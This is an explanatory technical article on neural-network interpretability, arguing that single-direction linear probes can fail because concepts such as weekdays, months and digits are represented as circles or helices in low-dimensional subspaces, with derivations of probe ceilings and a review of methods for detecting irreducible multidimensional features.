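# Multidimensional features as an explanation of why single-direction probes fail

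## What does a single-direction probe measure, and why might it fail?

A probe is a small model trained to read information from a larger neural network. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the numbers it computes internally, and train the probe to predict a property of each input from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or which day of the week it mentions. The simplest probes compute a single weighted sum of these numbers and treat the result as the answer, which geometrically means reading the property along one direction.

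Single-direction probes work well for many concepts but badly for others, including some that the network clearly uses. Two common explanations are that other concepts in the same space add noise to the probe's reading, or that the network encodes the concept nonlinearly. A third possibility is that the concept is a multidimensional feature, whose values are points in a small linear subspace of two or more dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, could be arranged around a circle in a plane. No single direction can fully represent such a feature.

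### What the probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector called the activation, which often contains several thousand numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations that people usually probe come from the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a communication channel that all the model's components share. Each layer has an attention module, which mainly moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read the current vector and add their output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running total,

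$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the terms in the sum are the outputs of layer $k$'s two components. Because everything goes into one sum, the same vector can carry the identity of the word, facts about its context and the model's emerging prediction all at once. Nothing in the architecture reserves particular coordinates for particular concepts, either. A concept can lie along any direction, and the probe has to find that direction from examples.

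A single-direction probe computes a prediction $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector with one weight for each component of $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The researcher collects activations with known labels and picks the $w$ and $b$ that bring the predictions closest to the labels. Because the prediction depends on $x$ only through its dot product with $w$, two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$ get the same prediction, however far apart they are.

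Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) describe an experiment in which a single-direction probe failed, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 800 three-digit sums such as "652+185", took the activation at the equals sign, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give. They did this for each of the model's 26 layers, training on 70% of the sums and testing on the rest. The single-direction probe, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number, did poorly at every layer. Three other kinds of probe, trained on the same activations, reached about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers.

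### How researchers score a probe

When the label is a number, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. When the label is a category, the usual score is accuracy, the share of examples the probe gets right.

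A probe can have a high R-squared but low accuracy after rounding. For example, a probe that outputs 6.6 whenever the digit is 6 loses very little R-squared, but its output rounds to 7, so it gets every 6 wrong. Sun and colleagues report accuracy after rounding, so their result shows that no single direction gave the digit exactly, but the best direction may still have carried some information about it.

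A probe's score is meaningful only on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. The probe in the addition experiment had more than two thousand weights but was trained on only 560 sums. With more weights than examples, a linear formula can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

Even a good held-out score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by training probes to predict part-of-speech tags from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions,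 scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its 0.1-point gain on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encoded them nonlinearly.

A related control shuffles the real labels among the examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether a model will recover or fail on a question. It shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so the control probe can still exploit any link between position and success. The real probes had a higher AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example) than the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Controls like these guard against a score that is too high, but not against one that is too low.

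### Three different things called a linear probe

Much confusion about failed probes arises because people use "linear probe" for at least three readouts that require very different properties of the activations.

Regression on one direction uses the formula above to output a number. It works well only if the values fall in order along a line with roughly even spacing, which is a demanding condition for a concept with ten values. Sun and colleagues use "linear probe" to mean this kind of regression.

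A yes/no classifier also computes one weighted sum, but it only compares that sum with a threshold. The "yes" examples must fall on one side and the "no" examples on the other, in any order. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 probing datasets, all of this type, with questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. Success on such questions is weak evidence about concepts with many values. For example, a yes/no probe for "Tuesday" may work perfectly on activations from which regression cannot recover the number of the day.

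A multiclass linear probe has one direction $w_i$ per class. It computes a score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for each class and picks the highest. Adding the same vector to every $w_i$ changes all the scores equally and leaves the choice the same, so only the differences between directions matter. With $n$ classes, at most $n-1$ of these differences are independent, so the probe can use up to $n-1$ dimensions. That is six for the days of the week and nine for the ten digits. Hewitt and Liang's "linear probe" was of this type and had 45 tags, so it could use up to 44 dimensions.

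Linear probes can therefore either find or miss the digit in the same activations, depending on the type of linear probe. Both happened with Gemma's activations, where a multiclass linear probe was one of the three probes that reached 92%. The other two were a small neural network and a circular probe, which computes two weighted sums, treats them as coordinates in a plane, and reads the digit from the angle.

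### Looking without labels

Probes need labels, and they need someone to guess in advance what the network represents. Two other tools start from the activations alone.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of activations and finds the direction in which they spread the most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting the first two or three components shows roughly how the activations are arranged. In Sun and colleagues' plots, the digits are mixed together at layer 15 and form a rough circle of clusters at layer 25.

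However, a direction with large spread is not necessarily relevant. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that gave a clock time and a day. The leading component followed the clock time almost entirely. The circle of weekdays appeared only in the plane of the next two components, so a plot of the leading component alone would not have shown it.

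A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction error and heavy use of the dictionary, so only a few entries are active for any one input. Many entries match recognisable concepts, but each entry is a single direction, so a concept that fills a plane tends to be split across several of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped entries that point in similar directions and found weekdays and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

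### Storing more features than dimensions

The dictionary in a sparse autoencoder usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. The reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks do this when features are rarely active. In their simplest case, a network stores two features in one number.

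Suppose features A and B are each either on or off, and the network stores A minus B. A value of 1 means only A is on, −1 means only B is on, and 0 means both are off or both are on. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on together for only one in ten thousand, so this encoding loses almost no information.

A probe that reads A from this number with a weighted sum still does badly, because whenever B is on, it lowers the reading for A by as much as A would raise it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that the best possible linear readout has an R-squared of one half, however rare the features are. Replacing negative values with zero, as many networks do between layers, recovers A exactly except when both features are on, so the network can use A even though a linear probe reads it poorly.

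The error that B adds to the reading of A is called interference. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular than in this extreme case, so each feature interferes less with the others, but more features may be active at once.

### One hypothesis, two claims

Probing along directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues propose that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and that when several features are active with strengths $x_i$, the activation is the sum of the vectors $x_i W_i$. If that is right, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is the natural way to read a feature, and adding a multiple of its direction is the natural way to change it.

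Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's original proponents, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. By linearity, Olah means that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and that a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Neither property limits how many dimensions a feature takes up. A circle of weekdays can satisfy both, as long as a fainter Tuesday lies closer to the zero point in the same direction and moving from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the angle.

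Olah considers the claim that features add and scale far more important than the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features need two or three dimensions, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights are open again. Engels and colleagues, whose work prompted the clarification, accept the distinction. Their circles are linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only because that subspace is not a line. It is clearer to keep the word "nonlinear" for encodings that break addition or scaling. Barez and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples to both claims.

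### Three explanations of a failed probe

With the two claims apart, the competing explanations are easier to state.

Interference can make a probe fail even when the concept has its own direction. Other active features push the probe's reading up or down, and the probe cannot subtract all of them at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two conditions that people often treat as one: a network may represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible, which means that no set of weighted sums recovers them accurately. The size of the error depends on how many features are active together and how their directions overlap.

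A multidimensional feature violates only the assumption that a concept is represented along one dimension. The concept's values are spread over a plane or some other small subspace, and a single-direction probe projects them onto a line, where values that were far apart can overlap. This would happen even if no other feature were active. The explanation requires the subspace to be irreducible, which roughly means that it isn't just a collection of separate one-dimensional features. A probe that reads enough dimensions at once should recover the information that a single direction loses.

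In a nonlinear encoding, the representations of concepts don't combine by addition, or don't scale with the strength of the concept. For example, a network might use a different direction for the same concept depending on which other concepts are present. No small linear subspace would then contain the concept, so reading a few more dimensions would not be enough. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can build such encodings over several layers, but suspect that they are generally inefficient.

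These explanations are compatible. Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which an activation is the sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace nearly at right angles to the others. If this is right, a single-direction probe for the day of the week flattens the circle of days onto a line, and the other features in the sentence interfere with its output. A multiclass probe would avoid the flattening, but the other features would still interfere.

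At first, all three deserve less attention than some more ordinary possibilities. The training set may be too small. The labels may be wrong. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, the majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the official labels. If the vote is right, a flawless probe for grammaticality would score about 75% on that dataset. The probe may also be reading the wrong layer. In the addition experiment, small neural-network probes at layer 5 could read the digits of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the digit of the answer became readable only at much later layers. Finally, the model may not represent the concept, but a low score cannot establish this, and Barez and colleagues list inferring it from a low score among the misuses of probing.

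None of these causes explains the failure on Gemma's digits, because the multiclass probe was trained on the same activations, labels and 560 sums and decoded the digit, even though it had far more weights to fit.

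## Why does one direction misread a circle even when there is no noise?

The arrangement of the values alone can cause a failure like the one on Gemma's digits. An idealised case with no other features, no noise and enough data shows how.

Suppose a network places the seven days, numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, at equal angles on a circle of radius 1. Day $k$ then lies at angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, at the point $(\cos\theta_k, \sin\theta_k)$. Engels and colleagues found a similar arrangement, with days clustered at the corners of a heptagon and months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure. The real heptagon is a little irregular. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, where equal spacing would give 51.4°.

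### The best reading of the day's number

A single-direction probe on this plane computes $\hat{y}_k = a\cos\theta_k + b\sin\theta_k + c$, where least squares gives the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that minimize $\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - k)^2$. The derivation is as easy for $n$ values as for seven, so let $\theta_k = 2\pi k/n$ with $k$ running from 0 to $n-1$.

Over a full circle of three or more equally spaced points, the cosines and the sines each sum to zero, their products sum to zero, and their squares each sum to $n/2$. The three coefficients therefore don't affect one another:

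$$c = \frac{n-1}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{2}{n}\sum_k k\cos\theta_k = -1, \qquad b = \frac{2}{n}\sum_k k\sin\theta_k = -\cot\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

Putting them together gives the fitted values,

$$\hat{y}_k = \frac{n-1}{2} - \frac{\sin\big((2k+1)\pi/n\big)}{\sin(\pi/n)}.$$

The variation that the fit explains is $\tfrac{n}{2}(a^2+b^2) = n/(2\sin^2(\pi/n))$. The total variation of the numbers 0 to $n-1$ around their mean is $n(n^2-1)/12$. R-squared is the first divided by the second:

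$$R^2 = \frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi/n)}.$$

For seven days this is 0.66, for twelve months it is 0.63, and as $n$ grows it falls towards $6/\pi^2$, about 0.61. These values are upper limits, because the calculation assumes perfect data and the best possible weights. The formula is a special case of a result in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which derives the exact error of a linear readout for equally spaced values on a loop.

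For the week, the fitted values are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best reading | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |
| Rounded | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The probe gets only Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday right. Monday and Sunday account for 85% of the squared error because they are neighbours on the circle but are numbered 0 and 6. As a point moves round the circle, any weighted sum of its coordinates rises smoothly for half a turn and falls smoothly for the other half, whereas the day's number climbs for six steps and then drops from 6 to 0 in one. Starting the week on another day leaves R-squared unchanged and moves the large errors to the new first and last days.

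The rounded score depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction. Least squares stretches the readings to reduce the two big errors at the seam, which makes other days round to the wrong value. Shrinking both weights by a quarter lowers R-squared from 0.66 to 0.62 but gets five days right, Tuesday to Saturday. No choice of weights and constant gets more than five. A poor rounded score like the one Sun and colleagues reported for digits is therefore consistent with a circle, but its exact size is not very informative because it can change a lot with the amount of shrinkage used in training.

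### What a second direction adds

A circular probe can use both coordinates to read the day from the angle. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained the probe's two weighted sums to match the cosine and sine of the value's angle, then converted them into a number with the two-argument arctangent, which covers the full circle. In the ideal week, this method gives exactly 0 through 6, and rounding still gives the right day if the angle is off by up to 25.7°. The weighted sums are still linear, but the arctangent adds the sudden drop at the seam that no weighted sum can produce.

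The seven readings in the table are all different, so without noise a lookup table could turn each one back into the right day. However, the readings are out of order (Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday), and some are close together. Tuesday and Wednesday are 0.19 radii apart along the probe's direction, whereas neighbouring days in the plane are 0.87 apart. No other direction keeps every pair of days further apart than 0.19 radii. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day scatter by about 0.23 radii even after subtracting the shift that the preceding words give to all seven days, so a lookup table would often confuse the closest pairs. With an even number of values, the least-squares direction can give some of them the same reading. For example, March and April both get a reading of 1.77 on an ideal circle of months.

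### The same circle with different questions

Whether one direction fails also depends on the question it is used to answer. A direction pointing from the centre of the circle to Monday can answer "Is it Monday?" perfectly. Monday has a reading of 1, Tuesday and Sunday have readings of 0.62, and the other days are lower still, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Monday from the rest. The same works for every other day, because the days are the corners of a convex polygon and a straight line can cut off any one corner.

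But the room for error shrinks quickly as the number of values $n$ grows. The gap between the chosen value and its neighbours is $1-\cos(2\pi/n)$, or roughly $2\pi^2/n^2$ for large $n$, so doubling $n$ cuts it to about a quarter. A multiclass linear probe does better with the same two dimensions. If its $n$ weight vectors point at the $n$ corners, the nearest corner gets the highest score, and the boundary between two neighbours runs halfway between them. The gap is then the full distance between neighbours, $2\sin(\pi/n)$, which only about halves when $n$ doubles.

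| Number of values | R-squared ceiling for the number | Gap for "is it this value?" | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The last two columns are in radii. With 100 values, a separate yes/no probe for each value has about a thirtieth of the room for error of a multiclass probe. This may be why yes/no probes do poorly in spaces with few dimensions. *The role of dimensionality reduction in linear classification* (2014) describes experiments on two-dimensional data in which classifiers that were each trained to separate one class from the rest did not always classify perfectly.

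Models have to pack many values into few dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the running count of characters in a line of text along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Levy and Geva trained circular probes on numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With one circle for each decimal digit, the probes recovered every digit of 91% and 92% of held-out numbers. With a single circle for all 2,000 values, they recovered fewer than 1%. The low score could be due to crowding, since neighbours on such a circle would be only 0.003 radii apart, or the models may have no such circle.

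Even without noise, a threshold along one direction can only answer a yes-or-no question if the "yes" values are side by side on the circle, because a straight line divides the circle into two unbroken arcs. On a circle of days, it can separate the weekend from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Whether a month has 31 days is even harder to read this way, because the answer changes ten times around the year. The best line through the circle of months classifies eight of the twelve correctly, compared with seven for always answering "yes".

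A single direction does even worse at separating alternating months (January, March, May and so on against the other six). The average position of each group is the centre of the circle, so the R-squared of the best fit is exactly zero. Yet a multiclass probe on the same plane classifies every month correctly, and the month determines whether its number is odd or even.

One threshold can answer $n(n-1)+2$ yes/no questions about $n$ values on a circle. In $n(n-1)$ of these, the "yes" values form an arc, which can start at any of the $n$ values and contain from 1 to $n-1$ of them. The other two are "always yes" and "always no". The total is 44 of the 128 possible questions about days and 134 of the 4,096 about months.

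### Few dimensions for many values

The shortfall does not arise simply because the days take up more than one dimension. Suppose that each day had its own unit vector $v_k$, at right angles to the other six. A probe could then use the weights

$$w = \sum_{k=0}^{6} k\,v_k,$$

and since $v_j \cdot v_k$ is zero unless $j = k$, the reading for day $k$ would be exactly $k$. This arrangement takes up more dimensions than the circle, but one direction reads the number with an R-squared of 1. The same direction-finding trick would work for any other labels, including the alternating ones.

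The points don't have to be at right angles either. One direction can match any labels for seven points if the points span six dimensions, the most that seven points can span. A weighted sum over $d$ dimensions plus a constant has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, so it can match $d+1$ arbitrary labels exactly, but no more. In a plane the limit is three labels, and the formula for R-squared gives exactly 1 when $n = 3$. With seven days in a plane, numbers assigned at random would give an average R-squared of one third. The calendar numbering reaches 0.66 because it follows the order of the circle except at the seam.

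Gupta and colleagues report that the seven weekday centroids in Llama 3.1 8B span six dimensions, not just the two that contain the main circle. One direction could therefore recover the day's number perfectly from the centroids. Whether it can do so from individual activations depends on how far apart the days are in the other four dimensions.

### What extra harmonics make readable

The extra dimensions are easiest to understand as further circles. The circle used so far is one harmonic, in which the values go round once. Another harmonic occupies its own plane and places value $k$ at angle $2\pi mk/n$, so that the values go round $m$ times. For seven days there are three such harmonics, with $m$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, and together they fill the six available dimensions. The derivation above carries over with $\pi m/n$ in place of $\pi/n$, so harmonic $m$ adds

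$$\frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi m/n)}$$

to the R-squared of the best single direction. The three contributions for the week are 0.664, 0.204 and 0.132, which sum to 1.

Accuracy after rounding improves less steadily. With $m = 1$ and $m = 2$ available, R-squared is 0.87, but least squares still gets only three days right, now Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Monday has a reading of 1.00 and Tuesday 0.20. All seven readings match only when the last harmonic is added.

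When there are many values, the harmonics' contributions to R-squared approach $6/\pi^2$ times $1, \tfrac14, \tfrac19$ and so on, so ten harmonics are enough for an R-squared of 0.94. Karkada and colleagues explain this pattern as a truncated Fourier series, in which a sum of waves approximates a straight line and each missing wave leaves some error near the seam. They found a similar gain with historical years, which form an open curve instead of a loop. A linear probe on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) predicted the years more accurately when it was fitted on more of the wave-like components.

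For months, the extra harmonics correspond to recognisable questions:

- The harmonic that goes round twice a year puts January with July. One direction in its plane separates the months around the two solstices (May to July and November to January) from the other six.
- The harmonic that goes round four times puts January, April, July and October at one point, so one direction can pick out the first month of each quarter.
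- The harmonic with $m = 6$ has no plane. Its sine is always zero and its cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so it is a single direction that answers exactly the odd-or-even question that the main circle could not.

More generally, one direction can reproduce any quantity that is a weighted sum of the waves present, plus a constant. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which uses this fact by searching for whichever functions of a concept are linearly readable.

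Some of these harmonics appear in practice. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) computed month embeddings from word co-occurrences in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The months advanced by a median of 31° per step in one plane and 66° in another, close to the ideal 30° and 60°. With only those two harmonics and ideal spacing, the ceiling for reading the month's number would be 0.79 instead of 0.63.

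Without noise, the radius of each circle does not matter, because the probe can use larger weights on a smaller circle. But those weights also magnify any noise. Suppose the second and third weekday circles have a tenth of the radius of the main one, and each coordinate has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best R-squared is then 0.76, compared with 0.98 if all three circles were full size. Small circles are more likely than full-size ones. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the radius shrinks as $m$ grows, eventually in proportion to $1/m$, if the association between two words fades exponentially with their distance in time. A probe on real activations may therefore behave almost as if only the main circle were there, even when the centroids span as many dimensions as possible.

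### From a circle to a helix

Representations of numbers can be both linear and circular. Suppose a network represents the number $N$ by three coordinates: $cN$ along an axis, and $\cos(2\pi N/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi N/10)$ in a plane perpendicular to it. As $N$ increases, the point moves along a helix, completing one turn every ten numbers.

The direction along the axis gives a number's size perfectly. It predicts the units digit poorly, because the digit returns to zero every ten numbers while the position along the axis keeps increasing. For the numbers 0 to 99, the best single direction for predicting the units digit has an R-squared of 0.636, barely more than the 0.635 from the best direction in the circle's plane. The angle in that plane gives the digit exactly. A researcher who probed only for size would conclude that the network represents numbers along a line, and one who regressed only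 on the units digit might think that the network hardly represents the digit.

Having the circle as well as the axis helps protect a model against small errors. Levy and Geva point out that if a model stores only a number's size, a 1% error is enough to turn 120 into 121, but an error that small would not change a digit that has its own representation.

If a helix's only period is ten, one direction still cannot show whether a number is even. That requires a component with period two, which is again the alternating direction. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components with periods of two, five and ten in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. They also proved that a linear probe needs a component with a given period to read a number's remainder after division by that period, but that having the component does not guarantee the probe will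 work. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-ten signal than a transformer trained on the same text, yet linear probes on its embeddings identified the last digit no better than chance. Numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the directions carrying the signal that the groups for different digits overlapped.

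## What makes a feature irreducibly multidimensional?

A concept spread over two dimensions may not need both together, because two separate one-dimensional features also span a plane. If a network stores how formal a sentence is along one direction and how long it is along another, calling the pair a two-dimensional feature adds no information. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition that separates such pairs from features like the circle of weekdays.

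### The definition and four test cases

Engels and colleagues define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that sends each input in some set to a point in $d$-dimensional space. The feature is active on the inputs in that set. A day-of-the-week feature, for instance, is active on inputs that mention a day. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions whenever the feature is active:

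- **Separable:** $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. In symbols, $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, where $w$ is the first group's share of the inputs and $\delta(b)$ puts all of that group's probability at $b=0$.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. The first condition covers features that often occur together but describe different things. The second covers features that are not active at the same time.

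Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of a separable feature. Every place name has both, but knowing one reveals little about the other. The two are only approximately independent, since almost every town at 100° west is north of the equator, while towns at 60° west lie on both sides of it.

A one-hot encoding of dog breeds is an example of a mixture. Suppose each breed has its own unit vector at right angles to all the others, and let $b$ be the coordinate for beagles. Since $b$ is zero for every other breed, the feature splits into a beagle feature and a feature for the remaining breeds, and the two are never active together. Repeating the split leaves one feature per breed.

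A Gaussian cloud (a normal distribution in several dimensions) is always separable. Even if the cloud is tilted and elongated, rotating the axes to line up with it makes the coordinates independent. A feature can therefore spread equally in every direction across a plane and still be reducible.

A continuous circle is irreducible. No matter how it is rotated, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line also meets the circle in at most two points, which have zero probability if the values are spread evenly around the circle.

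Circular features with only a few values are harder to classify. Four equally common values, such as the seasons, form a square. If the axes run parallel to its sides, one coordinate separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other separates summer and autumn from winter and spring. These coordinates are independent, so the feature is a pair of yes/no features.

The seven days of the week can't be separated in this way, but they do satisfy the mixture formula. If $b$ is the distance from the line through Monday and Thursday, then $b$ is zero for those two days and nonzero for the other five, which is all the formula requires. By the same argument, any finite set of points is a mixture. Engels and colleagues also describe a mixture more strictly, as two features that are never active at the same time. Under that description, every day would have to lie on one of two perpendicular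 lines, but two lines can pass through at most four points of a circle. The days are therefore reducible under the formula and irreducible under the stricter description, so it is more useful to measure how reducible a feature is than to classify it as reducible or irreducible.

### Two indices

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b).$$

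Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another, so an index of zero means the feature is fully separable.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the feature's points that fit into a thin band around one line:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right).$$

Here $v$ and $c$ set the direction and position of the line, and the band extends to either side by $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. In more than two dimensions, a hyperplane replaces the line. A clearly irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

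For equally common values spaced evenly on a circle, without noise and with a vanishingly thin band, both indices are easy to calculate:

| Number of values | Separability index (bits) | Largest share on one line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 2/7 |
| 12 | 1.58 | 1/6 |

Three evenly spaced values on a circle form the same triangle as three one-hot dog breeds, and a line through two corners contains two thirds of the points. Seven values on a circle form a heptagon, where a line through two corners contains only 2/7 of the points. Seven one-hot breeds instead occupy six dimensions, where a hyperplane can pass through six of the seven corners and so contain 6/7 of the points.

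Engels and colleagues estimate $S$ by trying 1,000 rotations and $M_\epsilon$ by gradient descent, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. With a band that thick, even a perfect continuous circle has an index of about 0.22, because a band just inside the rim covers a long stretch of arc. They judge a synthetic cloud with an index of 0.64 to be a likely mixture and another with 0.18 to be an unlikely one. An ideal heptagon has an index of 0.29, so the weekdays would fall nearer the irreducible end, but there is no natural cut-off.

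### Superposition with subspaces

The definition gives a precise form to the idea of superposition with low-dimensional features. An activation $x$ is

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is a point in the low-dimensional space of feature $i$, and is zero when the feature is inactive. The matrix $V_i$ maps that space into the activation space. Engels and colleagues assume that few features are active at once and that each is irreducible. The features' subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of a unit vector in one and a unit vector in another is at most some small $\delta$.

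A network can still fit a very large number of features under this hypothesis. The paper proves that the number of available subspaces can grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation space. In its lower bound, however, the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, so the exponent for two-dimensional features is about a quarter of that for one-dimensional ones. If the true number is close to this bound, a network could fit far more features by keeping each one's dimension small. The paper's upper bound is far higher, so it is unknown how much higher-dimensional features actually reduce the number that fit.

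### Searching for planes

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features without labels, even though each dictionary entry is a single direction. Two entries could span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would need both to be active, and the training penalty discourages this. If many entries are spread around the circle, fewer need to be active at once. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a toy experiment in which autoencoders covered a circle with more entries and slightly reduced their total loss by doing so. Neighbouring entries then point in similar directions, so grouping entries by direction should bring the circle's entries together.

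The search in GPT-2 had four steps:

1. Sort roughly 25,000 dictionary entries from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the activations from that cluster's entries alone, which removes most other features. Skip any activation that uses none of them.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and compute both indices in the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Average the results.
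4. Rank the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$.

The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. But the authors had already picked out all three by eye, after looking through about half of the clusters, so the ranking shows that the indices agree with human judgement on these cases. That is weaker evidence than if the indices had found the clusters first. The ranking also depends on how one combines the indices. When the authors sorted the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two rank numbers, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

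In Mistral 7B, a similar method gave about 2,700 clusters. Inspecting roughly 2,000 of them revealed circles of weekdays and months, but no other interpretable feature that was clearly irreducible. The paper lists several possible reasons: most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss them, people may fail to recognise them, or there may be few to find.

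The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. The circle shrinks as the strength falls, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, as expected from Olah's scaling condition.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The days in these plots sit in seven clusters with gaps between them. They could be seven labels that happen to form a ring, or samples from a continuous representation of time. Points in the gaps would lower the mixture index and make it more natural to treat the circle as one object, though irreducibility does not strictly require continuity. Olah's note for Anthropic suggests looking for such points, for example by checking whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

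Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took activations from layer 30, and projected them onto the plane of the plain weekday names. The early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. In the autoencoder's weekday plane, a "weekend" region also lay between Saturday and Sunday, and in the month plane "winter" fell between December and January. However, "weekend" and "winter" are separate words, so they could be extra labels on the ring.

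Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with explicit clock times in Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion. The shifts went in the expected direction but were at most 6.3°, roughly a seventh of the smallest gap between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. The model represented the hour, but along an axis at 88° to the weekday plane.

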